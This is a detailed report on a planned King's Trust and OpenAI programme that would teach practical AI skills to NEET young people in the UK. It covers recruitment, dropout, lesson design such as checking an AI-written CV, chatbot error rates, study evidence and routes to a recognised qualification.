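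People who have been NEET for a year or more are less likely than others to seek careers advice from most sources, except printed material and AI tools, according to Prospects Luminate. Leaflets in GP surgeries and food banks may therefore work better than a stall at a careers fair. OpenAI could also mention the course when a young person in the UK asks ChatGPT for help finding work. That would be cheap, but it wouldn't reach anyone who doesn't use ChatGPT, and Movement to Work found that very few NEET young people used generative AI to look for jobs.

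### First contact and practical help

Many of the young people Milburn met had applied for dozens of jobs and heard nothing back. If the Trust takes two weeks to reply to their online form, some will assume they have been ignored again. A quick call or message from a named person would cost little. YouGov's respondents often asked for someone to turn to for personal advice, although the survey did not test whether having one makes people more likely to enrol.

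Small costs can stop people from attending. Policy Connect, a think tank, criticised Milburn's interim report for failing to examine the costs that make education and training hard to afford. The think tank pointed to the 16 to 19 Bursary Fund, which helps students with such costs, as part of the problem. If a return bus journey costs £5, fares for eight sessions come to £40, which equals OpenAI's entire donation per place.

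Online lessons save participants the bus fare but require a device, a data connection and somewhere quiet to work. A phone is enough for trying out a chatbot, but it is poorly suited to checking a long document or editing a spreadsheet. The Trust could lend laptops and pay for data, and should ask participants before the first lesson whether they need either.

Health is a bigger obstacle. In the Department for Work and Pensions' survey, 46% of respondents had a diagnosed mental health or neurodevelopmental condition, such as anxiety or autism. Of those who were taking no steps towards the job or course they wanted, 55% said their health was the reason, and 13% mentioned caring responsibilities. The Trust can help anxious participants by keeping groups small, letting them visit the room beforehand and allowing them to miss a session and catch up. Some might start online and join a group later.

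Some young people will also worry about losing benefits. Jobseekers who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, have to spend an agreed amount of time looking for work. The Trust would need jobcentre staff to count the course towards that time. Young people who claim because of poor health may fear that attending a course will be taken as evidence that they can work.

The debate over Milburn's proposed cuts is likely to make that fear worse. Young people will keep the benefits they are eligible for while the government considers the report, but the White Paper could change the rules before the partnership ends. The Trust should have someone check each applicant's benefits position before they enrol, and should avoid general assurances that may soon be out of date.

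### From 25,000 sign-ups to completions

Some people will drop out at every stage, and the number will depend mostly on what the Trust asks of them. Almost everyone who turns up to a one-day workshop may finish it, while free online courses that people take alone usually lose most of those who sign up. A tutored course lasting several weeks might fall in between.

Suppose the Trust runs a course of that kind and 25,000 people sign up, 60% of them NEET. The percentages in the table are assumptions, and each is a share of the people remaining after the previous stage. They are lower for NEET participants, who on average have more health problems and less recent experience of work or study.

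| Stage | NEET | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign up | 15,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Respond to the Trust and prove eligible | 11,250 (75%) | 9,000 (90%) | 20,250 |
| Attend the first session | 6,750 (60%) | 7,200 (80%) | 13,950 |
| Complete the course | 4,050 (60%) | 5,760 (80%) | 9,810 |

On these assumptions, fewer than 10,000 people complete the course. NEET young people make up 60% of those who sign up but only 41% of those who finish. The Trust could still report 25,000 sign-ups, although only 4,050 NEET young people had completed the course. For 25,000 people to finish, nearly 64,000 would need to sign up.

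If extra support from the Trust raised each of the three NEET percentages in the example by ten points, about 6,250 NEET young people would finish, an increase of more than half. The Trust could try to do this cheaply by calling people the day before their first session and whenever they miss one. Keeping the wait between sign-up and the first session short should also help, because people's lives and motivation can change a lot in a month.

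### Filling places with the easiest people to reach

If the partnership fails its priority group, the most likely reason is that it filled up with people who are easy to recruit. This practice, known as "creaming", is common in employment programmes and can happen without bad intentions. Staff with a large target and £40 per person will naturally turn to colleges, schools and confident jobseekers, who answer emails and turn up on time.

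Creaming can also make a weak course look successful. Going by the return rates in Milburn's interim report, about 65% of people who have been NEET for less than a year will be in work or education a year later, compared with 25% of those who have been NEET for longer. If the Trust recruited only from the first group, it could report a 65% success rate for a course that had no effect.

To show whether this is happening, the Trust could publish five facts about participants at both sign-up and completion:

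- whether they were unemployed, economically inactive or not NEET at all
- how long they had been out of work and education
- whether they had ever had a job
- whether a health condition limited the work they could do
- whether they claimed benefits

Readers could then compare participants with the national figures. For example, 62% of NEET young people nationally are economically inactive. If only 20% of the Trust's NEET participants were inactive, the Trust would have recruited mainly jobseekers.

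That could be defensible, since a short AI course may suit jobseekers best. But the Trust should then describe the programme as one for jobseekers, and funders should not assume it has dealt with the larger, inactive group.

The Trust also needs to record each person's status before the first lesson. ONS counts anyone who has had job-related training in the last four weeks as in education or training. A participant could therefore stop counting as NEET after a single session, then count as NEET again a month later without having found a job.

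## Choosing and teaching practical AI skills

The Trust will have little time with most participants, perhaps seven hours of group teaching each if half of OpenAI's £40 per person goes on other costs. That is enough to teach the basics. Each skill below depends on the ones before it.

### What a beginner needs to learn

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces likely text in response to what the user types. Developers train the model on a huge amount of writing, then train it further to give helpful answers. Many chatbots can also search the web. Likely text is usually true, but a chatbot can state something false as confidently as something true.

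Half an hour on how AI works is probably enough for a seven-hour course, though some courses for young people spend much longer on it. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Experience AI* reports that 89% of students said they better understood what AI and machine learning are after Experience AI lessons. But that is the students' own opinion, and understanding AI is different from using it well at work.

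One practical skill is giving an AI tool a task with enough context. The prompt "Write a reply to a customer about a late parcel" will produce a bland reply. The result improves if the learner adds that the parcel will arrive on Thursday, that the shop can't offer a refund, and that the reply should be under 100 words. Beginners often leave out facts that seem obvious to them, so a useful exercise is to ask what a new colleague would need to know to do the same task.

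Learners should check a chatbot's answer by comparing names, dates and prices with the original source, opening any links and redoing important sums. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure is a poor check, because it may repeat a mistake or change a correct answer.

Learners should not enter passwords, bank details, customers' personal information or an employer's confidential documents into a chatbot unless the employer has approved that use. They can often replace a real name with "the customer" and get an equally good answer.

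A chatbot is a bad choice when a mistake would be serious and the learner has no way to spot it. For example, someone who wants to know whether a job will reduce their benefits should ask an adviser. A chatbot is also a bad choice when the employer forbids it or when the learner needs to practise the task themselves.

**How to direct an AI agent.** An agent is an AI system that works towards a goal in several steps, such as searching websites, filling in a spreadsheet and sending emails. A beginner could ask one to list ten shop vacancies within a 30-minute bus ride, then check each closing date before applying. The learner should give the agent access only to what it needs and require it to ask before sending, buying or deleting anything.

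Agents are best taught last because mistakes build up over a long task, and someone who can't check a single answer will struggle to check a series of them. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete five steps without a mistake only 77% of the time.

A seven-hour course could spend half an hour on how chatbots work, an hour on writing instructions, two hours on checking answers and half an hour on privacy, then an hour each on when to avoid AI, on agents and on a final task. Checking gets the most time because beginners can learn to write a decent instruction fairly quickly but need practice to spot a plausible mistake.

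### How often chatbots guess

Leading models differ greatly in how they respond to questions they can't answer. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer, out of all those it failed to answer correctly.

| Model and setting | Month in 2026 | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
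|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

The OpenAI figure comes from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026) and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026).

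The 59% figure is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. If a model answered 80 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean it answered about 12 of the other 20 wrongly and declined to answer eight. At 4%, it would give about one wrong answer and decline 19. A low rate does not show that a model knows more, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

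The test also differs from most office work, in which the user supplies the facts and the chatbot rewrites them. The figures can't predict how often a model will add a false line to a CV. But they are a good reason to teach learners that a confident answer may be a guess, and that this is more likely with some products than others.

### Existing courses

The Trust doesn't need to write everything itself. Skills England, the government's skills agency, published a list of basic skills in its *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026). The six skills are:

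- writing clear instructions for AI tools
- using AI for routine tasks
- using simple software to automate work
- adjusting a tool's settings to get better results
- understanding the risks of AI
- analysing information with AI, which includes checking its output for mistakes

The benchmark covers most of what a beginner needs. Its main gap is AI agents, because its only examples of automation are simple jobs such as sending reminders. It includes privacy only as a setting to adjust, which is not enough for someone who will handle customers' details.

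The government uses the benchmark to approve courses for AI Skills Boost, its free training programme. In January 2026 it raised the programme's target to 10 million workers by 2030. Amazon, Google and Microsoft helped build the 14 modules, which last between 20 minutes and nine hours, according to The Independent's *How to sign up for the UK government's free AI courses scheme*. People who complete a course covering all six skills get a virtual badge.

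| Course | Content | Time | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Skills Boost | The benchmark's six basic skills | 20 minutes to nine hours per module | A virtual badge for completing an approved course |
| OpenAI Academy | Free general resources on using AI | Varies by resource | No single final assessment |
| OpenAI's AI Foundations | Using AI for work tasks, with practice inside ChatGPT | At the learner's own pace | Part of OpenAI's certification scheme |
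| EY AI Skills Passport, as the Trust uses it in Northern Ireland | The language, opportunities and workplace uses of AI | An introductory session, then supported self-study | An event for those who complete it |

The Northern Ireland programme is the closest to what the Trust could offer across the UK. It is for people aged 16 to 30. According to Business in the Community Northern Ireland, EY volunteers introduce the course and talk about their own careers, then participants study by themselves with help from the Trust and its partner. The launch announcement did not specify the number of hours or mention a final test. The programme is cheap because EY supplies the course and the volunteers, but it relies on participants to keep going after the first session.

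AI Skills Boost is cheaper still, but its weaknesses matter more for beginners. Its courses are on the AI Skills Hub, a government website, alongside hundreds of others. Patel (2026) reported in *AI Skills Hub risks 'copy and paste of past failure'*, an article for the education newspaper FE Week, that about 60% of the site's courses charge a fee. Sue Pember of HOLEX, a network of adult education providers, told the newspaper that the site was hard to navigate and questioned whether it would help people with low skills or little digital confidence.

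The early figures support Pember's concern. The government counted a million completed courses between June 2025 and January 2026, including those taken by its partner companies' own employees, but didn't publish a breakdown. PwC UK (2026), the consulting firm that runs the programme, reports that the Hub attracted just over 2,000 registered users in its first seven months. The Hub has expanded since then, so the number is probably higher now. Still, the Trust should not expect many NEET young people to find and finish these courses alone.

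A sensible approach would be to use free modules for what young people can learn on screen and have tutors focus on checking, privacy and agents.

### A lesson on adapting a CV

Adapting a CV is a good way to teach participants to check AI output because they already know the facts and can use the result immediately. The government's Getting Job Ready with AI pilot in Barnsley similarly helps jobseekers use AI to adapt CVs and practise for interviews, according to its August 2026 announcement, *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work*.

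Suppose Sam, a 20-year-old who has never had a paid job, wants to work weekends in a convenience store. The store is advertising for someone reliable who can serve customers and use a till, and it lists a food hygiene certificate as "desirable".

Sam starts by spending 15 minutes, without AI, listing every fact about herself that might interest the shop: a GCSE in English, six Saturdays helping on her cousin's market stall, and regular care of two younger brothers. She will check the draft against this list later. She leaves out her address, phone number and date of birth, which the chatbot doesn't need.

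Next, she pastes in the advert and her list. She asks for a one-page CV in plain English for this vacancy that uses only the facts in the list. That last instruction makes invented details less likely but doesn't rule them out.

The draft looks good. Sam underlines every factual claim in it and looks for each one in her list.

| Line in the draft | Sam's list | What Sam does |
|---|---|---|
| GCSE in English | Included | Keeps it |
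| Served customers on a busy market stall for a year | Six Saturdays | Changes it to "six Saturdays" and removes "busy" |
| Level 2 food hygiene certificate | Not included | Deletes it and writes "willing to take food hygiene training" |

The false claim about the certificate is easy to miss because the advert mentions the certificate and everything around the claim seems right. It is also the most harmful mistake. The shop could ask to see the certificate, and might withdraw a job offer or dismiss Sam when she couldn't produce it. She would be responsible for the claim even though the chatbot wrote it.

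Sam corrects the lines by hand, because if she asked for a new draft she would have to check all of it. She then adds her contact details, closes the chatbot and describes her work on the stall to the tutor, as she would in an interview. She rewrites any sentence in the CV that she can't explain in her own words.

A chatbot might well produce a CV with no mistakes, which would spoil the exercise, so the tutor should bring a prepared draft containing several false claims for the whole group to check before their own. The lesson would take about 90 minutes and cost £4.38 per person in a group of 12, if the tutor costs £35 an hour.

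### What controlled studies have found

Experiments generally find that AI helps people with routine writing. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group took 40% less time on average and produced work that was 18% better in quality, and the gap between stronger and weaker writers narrowed.

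New workers can gain a lot in real jobs too. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents while their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the less experienced and less skilled ones improved by about 30%. The employer did not randomly choose who got the assistant first, so this evidence is slightly weaker than an experiment, but it covers months of ordinary work.

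AI does not help every beginner. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. They found no clear average effect among the 640 owners in the study, but owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The results might differ from those in the call centre because business advice is much harder to judge than a suggested reply to a customer.

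The evidence is mixed on whether people still perform well without the tool. When the assistant in the customer-support study stopped working, agents who had used it were still faster than before they got it, which suggests they had learned from its suggestions.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in maths practice than those without one. When they later took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. Another group used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help. They scored 127% higher in practice than students without a chatbot, and mostly avoided the drop in exam scores.

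Adults can have the same problem. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software developers to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools, with or without AI help. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations tended to do better than those who had the AI do the work. The sample was small, and people who ask for explanations may be better learners anyway.

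Only one of these experiments tested AI training, and the result was discouraging. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) recruited 758 management consultants and gave some of them a short introduction to writing instructions for AI. One task was a business problem chosen because the AI would tend to get it wrong. About 84.5% of consultants without AI solved it, compared with 70% of those with AI and 60% of those with both AI and the training. Perhaps the training made people trust the tool more. A single task and a brief introduction are weak evidence about longer courses, but the result suggests that people who are taught to write instructions for AI should also be taught to check its answers.

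None of these studies specifically recruited NEET young people, and all of them used models much weaker than today's. Better models should make fewer mistakes on the consultants' problem, but they won't necessarily prevent the loss of learning, because people who let a tool do all the work get no practice.

The Trust can apply these results without waiting for better ones. Participants should try a task before using AI, ask for explanations as well as answers, and see several examples of the chatbot being wrong. The course should end with one task they do alone, such as writing a short email to an employer.

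### One product or several

Teaching with one product is simpler because everyone sees the same screen, the tutor needs to know only one set of menus, and nervous beginners have one account to manage. ChatGPT would be the natural choice because OpenAI can advise on it and many participants will have heard of it.

The drawback of teaching with a single product is that learners may assume all AI behaves the same way. Someone who has used only a model that rarely declines to answer questions may not realise that other models often decline. Employers also choose their own software, so a participant trained on ChatGPT may end up using Microsoft's or Google's tools at work. A Barnsley College manager who took an introductory AI course for staff said it had helped him identify which tools suited which tasks.

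The Trust could teach most lessons with one main product and repeat two of them with another company's product. In the CV lesson, each half of the group could use a different product, then swap drafts with the other half to look for mistakes. This would add little time and reduce OpenAI's commercial advantage from the course.

### Tutors, online lessons and basic skills

Online lessons cost almost nothing per extra person, but nobody is there to notice when a learner accepts a false answer. OpenAI's own *Closing the AI guidance gap in education*, published six days before the partnership, argues that teachers become more important as AI becomes more capable. *A Strong and Safe Start with AI* (2025), OpenAI's proposals for teaching teenagers about AI, also calls for regular AI workshops in libraries, community centres and schools.

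A mixture of in-person and online teaching seems best for most participants. They could meet a tutor for the CV lesson and the final task, and do the simpler modules online in between. The first session should be in person where possible, because people are most likely to need help with logins and passwords then.

Participants who lack the skills that AI lessons require are harder to plan for. In her lesson, Sam has to read an advert closely, copy text between windows, and notice that "a year" is wrong. Barnsley's pilot avoids the problem by accepting only people already comfortable with everyday technology. That is reasonable for a small pilot, but if the Trust did the same, it would exclude some of the people it most wants to help.

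OpenAI's proposals for teenagers also treat good general education as the basis of AI literacy, since people need to know a subject to question an answer about it. The same applies to young adults. Someone who struggles with percentages can't tell whether a chatbot has worked out a discount correctly.

The Trust could start with a ten-minute exercise in which each person reads a short advert, edits a document and sends it as an attachment. Those who manage it could go straight to the AI lessons. The rest could join one of the Trust's longer courses and use AI in lessons on reading, digital skills and communication. A place on these courses would cost far more than £40.

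A chatbot can help some of these learners by putting a dense letter into simpler words or acting as a patient interviewer for someone who is afraid of real interviews. But they should also practise speaking to a person, because shops and care homes mostly hire staff to deal with people.

### Participants under 18

The partners have not announced an age limit, so some participants may be 16 or 17. The government is also piloting AI bootcamps for this age group in Lancashire and Greater Manchester, aimed at young people at risk of becoming unemployed after their GCSEs, according to Workplace Journal's *Government launches AI jobs scheme for young people* (2026).

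Existing courses have different age rules. The Northern Ireland programme starts at 16, while the government offers AI Skills Boost to "all UK adults", according to its announcement, *Free AI training for all*. OpenAI planned to open its certifications to students aged 18 and over in 2026. The Trust may therefore need different materials for 16- and 17-year-olds, even if the lessons cover the same skills.

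OpenAI applies default safeguards to users aged 13 to 17 and gives parents tools to manage their children's use. Its terms have also required under-18s to have permission from a parent or guardian. Some of the young people the Trust helps are in care or have lost contact with their families, so getting permission could be awkward. The Trust should agree in advance who can give permission for them, or let them use an account that the tutor controls.

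UK data protection law allows children aged 13 or over to consent to an online service's use of their data, but consent alone would not make a lesson safe. Before the course starts, the Trust should assess what personal data each product collects, where the company keeps it and for how long. Health information has extra legal protection, and participants might easily include it when they explain a gap in a CV. Tutors can avoid much of the risk by using made-up people in exercises and deleting the chats afterwards.

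Safeguarding, or protecting people from abuse and other harm, is a separate task. A 16-year-old might tell a chatbot about self-harm or violence at home during an exercise, and the tutor might never see it. Tutors should tell participants at the start that a chatbot is no substitute for a person they trust, and who at the Trust they can talk to. The Trust also needs to check the backgrounds of tutors and volunteers who work with under-18s, and train them to respond when a participant tells them something worrying. Many participants over 18 will have mental health conditions, so it would be wise to tell them the same things at the start.

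### Keeping lessons up to date

A lesson tied to one product can go out of date within months. If a tutor's handout from early 2027 includes screenshots, menu names, prices, usage limits or a list of the best models, those details will probably be wrong before the partnership ends in May 2028.

Advice about writing instructions also goes out of date, though more slowly. People used to learn special phrases that improved a chatbot's answers, but these are much less necessary with newer models. Explaining the task and supplying the facts is still useful because no model has a parcel's delivery date unless someone provides it or gives the model access to the delivery records.

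Checking AI output against a source, protecting other people's information and taking responsibility for the result should stay useful longest. As models improve, obvious mistakes become rarer and the remaining ones harder to find, so tutors will need subtler examples than an invented certificate. Learners will also spend more time supervising agents and less time editing single answers.

The Trust should therefore keep the lasting lessons separate from a short guide to each product, so that only the guides need rewriting every few months. If one tutor spent two seven-hour days rewriting them each quarter at £35 an hour, it would cost £2,940 over 18 months, or about 0.3% of OpenAI's donation.

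## Turning the training into a recognised qualification

Young people who have learned to check a chatbot's output still have to convince employers that they can do it. The Trust plans to help by offering "nationally recognised" AI qualifications, but that phrase has no fixed meaning in the UK.

In the strictest sense, a recognised qualification is a regulated one. A regulator approves an awarding organisation to design and award qualifications, then monitors its standards. A credit-rated course also has an official level and a number of credit points, but it need not be a regulated qualification. These courses are most common in Scotland, where colleges and other approved bodies can rate them.

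The phrase could also describe an employer-backed certificate, such as the EY AI Skills Passport that the Trust uses in Northern Ireland. Its value depends on what other employers think of EY and Microsoft. The loosest possibility is a digital badge, an online record that anyone can issue to show that someone has finished a course.

### Four regulators

Each UK nation runs its own education system and has its own regulator.

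| Nation | Regulator | Where to check a qualification |
|---|---|---|
| England | Ofqual | Register of Regulated Qualifications |
| Northern Ireland | CCEA | The same register |
| Wales | Qualifications Wales | Its own register |
| Scotland | Qualifications Scotland Accreditation, called SQA Accreditation until February 2026 | Its own register |

England and Northern Ireland share a register of qualifications, but a qualification on it may be approved in only one of them. Each entry shows where the qualification is approved, according to TQUK's *How can I check if a qualification is regulated?* Ofqual's approval gives a qualification no official status in Scotland or Wales, so the Trust would need all four regulators to accept an AI qualification before calling it regulated throughout the UK.

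The King's Trust already publishes different versions of its personal development qualification for different parts of the UK, according to its *Achieve Programme*. In Scotland, it offers the qualification at Levels 3, 4 and 5 of the Scottish framework. Scottish Level 5 is roughly equivalent to Level 2 elsewhere in the UK.

### Levels, hours and sizes

A qualification's level shows how difficult it is. Outside Scotland, Level 1 is about the standard of a low GCSE pass, Level 2 a good GCSE pass and Level 3 an A-level. Entry level is below Level 1.

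Guided learning hours are the time a typical learner spends being taught or assessed, in person or live online. The Department for Education defines total qualification time as those hours plus the time spent studying without direct supervision. One credit usually represents ten hours of total qualification time.

The words "award", "certificate" and "diploma" indicate how long a qualification takes. An award takes up to 120 hours in total, a certificate 121 to 369 hours, and a diploma 370 or more. A Level 1 diploma therefore takes longer than a Level 2 award, although it is easier.

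NCFE (2026), a large awarding organisation, offers two Level 2 qualifications in AI for the workplace. The award takes 80 hours, 60 of them guided, and the certificate takes 130 hours, 100 of them guided. Neither is a diploma, which would take more than 60 six-hour days even at its shortest.

NCFE's award covers what AI is, how to instruct it, how it uses data, and ethics. The longer certificate adds units on human oversight and on keeping skills up to date. Leaving oversight out of the award is a weakness, because supervising AI is becoming a larger part of using it.

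### The Trust as an awarding organisation

The Trust is already an awarding organisation and is listed as one in the Department for Education's *List of qualifications approved for funding*, which covers courses that can receive public money in England. Its qualifications there include a Level 1 Award in Employment, Teamwork and Community Skills (approved from 2011), a Level 2 Certificate in Personal Development and Employability Skills, and a Level 4 diploma in art.

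Scotland's regulator also lists the Trust as an awarding body, but the entry for *The Prince's Trust Award in Personal Development and Employability Skills* expired in 2022.

None of these qualifications is about AI. The closest thing the Trust is known to have is a session on generative AI skills. According to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts, the Trust had piloted the session on its Get Into employability courses by July 2025, when it advertised for a learning designer to improve the materials.

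The Trust may need wider permission before it can register an AI qualification. Ofqual limits each awarding organisation to particular levels and subjects, and lists these in a monthly table, *Awarding organisations: scope of recognition*. If the Trust's permission doesn't cover digital technology, the Trust could ask Ofqual to extend it. It might instead be able to register the qualification under preparation for work, a subject in which it already has an award.

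### From consultation to a first certificate

Once the Trust finishes its consultation, it must write a specification, which sets out what learners must show they can do. NCFE's specification, for example, requires them to improve an instruction to an AI tool after seeing the tool's first answer. The Trust also has to design the assessment and have people try it out.

Most vocational qualifications can then go straight onto Ofqual's register without Ofqual approving each one first. The other regulators have their own procedures.

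Next, the Trust has to approve the centres, which are the colleges, charities and other organisations that will teach and assess the course. Summit Qualifications UK, a small awarding organisation, takes 30 days to do this, or 20 for an extra £50 plus VAT, according to its *Centre Fees*. Centres that already teach the Trust's qualifications should need less checking, but their tutors will still need training.

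After the course, a tutor marks each learner's work and a colleague checks the marking. The awarding organisation then checks a sample from each centre before it issues certificates. The Trust has staff for this, including a head of assessment and quality who oversees the approval and monitoring of centres, investigates malpractice and handles appeals, according to an August job description (The King's Trust, *Head of Assessment & Quality*, 2026).

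The estimates below are for an award with 60 guided hours. The shorter teaching time assumes 15 hours a week and the longer one assumes five.

| Step | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Consult employers and decide what to offer | 1 month | 3 months |
| Write the specification and design the assessment | 2 months | 4 months |
| Register the qualification | 1 month | 2 months |
| Approve centres and train tutors | 1 month | 2 months |
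| Teach the first group | 1 month | 3 months |
| Assess, check and issue certificates | 1 month | 1 month |
| Total | 7 months | 15 months |

If the work began at the announcement, the first certificates would arrive between mid-June 2027 and mid-February 2028, leaving the Trust 11 months at the earliest date and three at the latest. It could save some time by doing several steps at once, as NCFE did with its AI qualifications. Their draft specification already had Ofqual numbers in July 2026, two months before the first full version.

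A faster option is to use another organisation's qualification. NOCN (*NOCN Group Launches New AI Awareness Qualifications...*) and SIAS offer Level 2 awards, in addition to NCFE's. A Level 1 award has been available since November 2024, according to IOEE's *UK's First Level 1 AI Qualification for Business* (2024). The Trust could start teaching one of these within weeks, but it would have less control over the content and would pay a fee for each learner.

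The Trust could also add AI tasks to its existing employability qualification, which may well be the best choice for participants who need help with more than AI. Gateway Qualifications, another awarding organisation, made a similar change in August 2026, when it added new teaching content to the units of its Level 2 business award, according to its *Qualifications being updated*.

### What a regulated award would cost

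NCFE charges £36 to register and certify each learner on its AI award. OpenAI's donation provides £40 per participant, so the fee would leave £4, enough for a little over an hour of group teaching.

The table uses the same teaching cost as before, £35 an hour for a group of 12. The one-day AI award is hypothetical, but regulated awards of that length are common in subjects such as food safety. Its fee is the amount Open Awards (2026), another awarding organisation, charged in 2025/26 for a short qualification with an online multiple-choice test.

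| Qualification | Guided hours | Teaching | Fee | Total per person | People £1m would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-day AI award | 7 | £20 | £13.50 | £34 | About 29,500 |
| NCFE's Level 2 award | 60 | £175 | £36 | £211 | About 4,700 |
| NCFE's Level 2 certificate | 100 | £292 | £64 | £356 | About 2,800 |

Of these, the donation could therefore fund only a one-day award for 25,000 people, and that would leave just £6 each for recruitment, rooms and equipment. A multiple-choice test is also a poor way to check whether someone can spot a false claim in a CV.

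The Trust would not charge itself a fee for its own qualification, but it would have to pay for the design and the checks. It could spare small charities the annual fees that some awarding organisations charge. Gateway Qualifications' *Fees and charges* lists a fee of £800 a year for each centre, which is £40 per person for a charity with 20 learners.

Public funding could cover these costs. In 2024/25, the Adult Skills Fund, which pays for adult courses in England, paid an hourly rate for a qualification's guided hours, according to a funding guide from Open Awards. At £6 an hour, for example, a 60-hour award would bring in £360 per learner, more than the £211 it would cost. This is a strong reason to choose a regulated qualification, although the Trust would need separate approval for funding, and 16- to 18-year-olds come under a different system.

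### OpenAI's own certifications

OpenAI's certifications are much cheaper to run because people study inside ChatGPT without a tutor. Learners complete real tasks instead of watching demonstrations, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's New AI Foundations Course Promises 'Job-Ready' Skills and Credential*. These tasks should test practical ability better than a multiple-choice quiz, but only the ability to use OpenAI's product.

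Analytics India Magazine reported that large employers agreed to pilot the courses and that OpenAI aims to certify 10 million Americans by 2030. Joining a pilot does not commit an employer to favouring applicants who have the certificate, and there is little public evidence of how British employers see it.

For OpenAI's certificate to have an official UK level, an awarding organisation would have to build a regulated qualification around the course, or a Scottish body would have to credit-rate it. The Trust could build such a qualification, but it would then be certifying skill with its donor's product. It would be better to base the qualification on tasks that learners can do with any company's tools, and to offer OpenAI's certificate as an optional extra.

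### Whether low-level qualifications lead to jobs or higher pay

When OpenAI launched the courses in December 2025, it said that workers with AI skills earn about 50% more than those without. That comparison can't show what a beginner would gain from a certificate, because workers with AI skills include software engineers and other specialists, who would probably earn more anyway.

Research on other low-level vocational qualifications is more relevant, and its findings are mixed. Alison Wolf's government-commissioned *Review of Vocational Education* (2011) estimated that at least 350,000 people aged 16 to 19 were getting little or no benefit from the education system. Wolf concluded that many low-level vocational qualifications had little or no value in the labour market.

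Later government research by Bibby and colleagues (2014) was more encouraging. They linked learners' course records in England to their tax and benefit records, and found that people who completed a Level 2 qualification later earned more, on average, than people who started one but didn't complete it. But those who finished may have been healthier or more motivated, and many of the courses were much longer than an 80-hour award.

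A new AI award will probably do little for pay by itself. The Department for Education's funding list had more than 16,000 entries in March 2026, and no employer can know them all. Four in ten NEET young people already have A-levels or higher qualifications, and they would gain little from another certificate at Level 1 or 2.

It could help someone with no GCSEs more, by giving them a first success and evidence of recent study to show a college. NCFE suggests that learners go on to other courses in digital skills, data or cyber security.

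The award may also become less distinctive. According to Woollacott (2026), in *AI to become GCSE subject under national curriculum overhaul*, the government plans to make AI a GCSE subject, with lessons expected to cover misinformation and online privacy. Future school leavers could then have a qualification that every employer recognises. People who have already left school would not have that GCSE, so they may need the Trust's award more.

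### Certifying a skill that changes quickly

An AI qualification may be out of date before its holder finds a job. Learners on NCFE's award have to try four types of prompt, including "few-shot" prompts, which contain examples of the answer the user wants. They also study tools that claim to detect AI-written text. Both topics could seem dated within a few years.

Registration also makes mistakes slower to fix. A tutor can rewrite a handout in an afternoon, but an awarding organisation that changes what learners must achieve has to update its assessments, retrain its centres and possibly go back to the regulators. The time and money might be better spent on extra teaching.

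On the other hand, digital qualifications can last if their requirements are general enough. A Level 1 digital skills award from OCNLR (2023) has been in use since January 2018 and is next due for review in April 2027. A qualification also gives learners something to aim for and requires the Trust to define what they should be able to do. Without one, an employer has only the applicant's word or a badge they may have earned by clicking through slides.

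The case for a regulated award is strongest for people who have few qualifications or want to go on to college. The Trust could offer them one and give everyone else a certificate of completion. If it does this, it should not say that all participants gained a qualification.

Cheating needs particular attention because a chatbot can now write most of a beginner's coursework. On NCFE's courses, learners sign a declaration that the work is their own and an assessor countersigns it, but this is weak protection. NCFE also accepts observation and recorded discussion as evidence, and the Trust should require at least one of these. A tutor could turn the CV exercise into a test by putting five false claims in a draft, watching each learner look for them and asking how the learner found each one.

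The Trust could print that task and its date on the certificate. A shop manager would learn more from "found and corrected five false claims in an AI-written CV, June 2027" than from "Level 1 Award".

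## From AI training to a first job

The partnership depends on the claims that employers want AI skills from people starting their first job and that beginners with those skills are more likely to find work. Both claims have some support, but most of the evidence is about office jobs and applicants with degrees or several years' experience.

### Which employers want AI skills

Demand for AI skills in the UK and the US roughly tripled between the mid-2010s and the mid-2020s, according to figures cited in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026). The paper also cites an estimate that job adverts asking for AI skills offer about 20% more pay than comparable adverts. These figures cover specialists as well as beginners, and the share of vacancies asking for AI skills may still be small even after tripling.

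In a YouGov survey for Microsoft, 54% of UK business leaders worried that their workforce lacked the skills to take advantage of AI, according to Catch22, a charity that has run AI courses with Microsoft. But a business can fill that gap by training its existing staff.

Half of young employees work in just three sectors: retail and wholesale, hospitality, and health and social care, according to *Young people and work*, Milburn's interim report. Warehouses and offices are also common places to start. Practical AI skills would be much more useful in some of these jobs than in others.

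| Work | What it demands of a beginner | Where practical AI skills might help |
|---|---|---|
| Shops | Serving customers, often in a smaller team than before | Replying to customers' messages |
| Social care | Background checks, mandatory training and often a driving licence | Drafting notes for a senior colleague to check |
| Hospitality | Confidence with customers and under pressure | Little, unless the job includes writing rotas or menus |
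| Warehouses | Speed and precision | Little |
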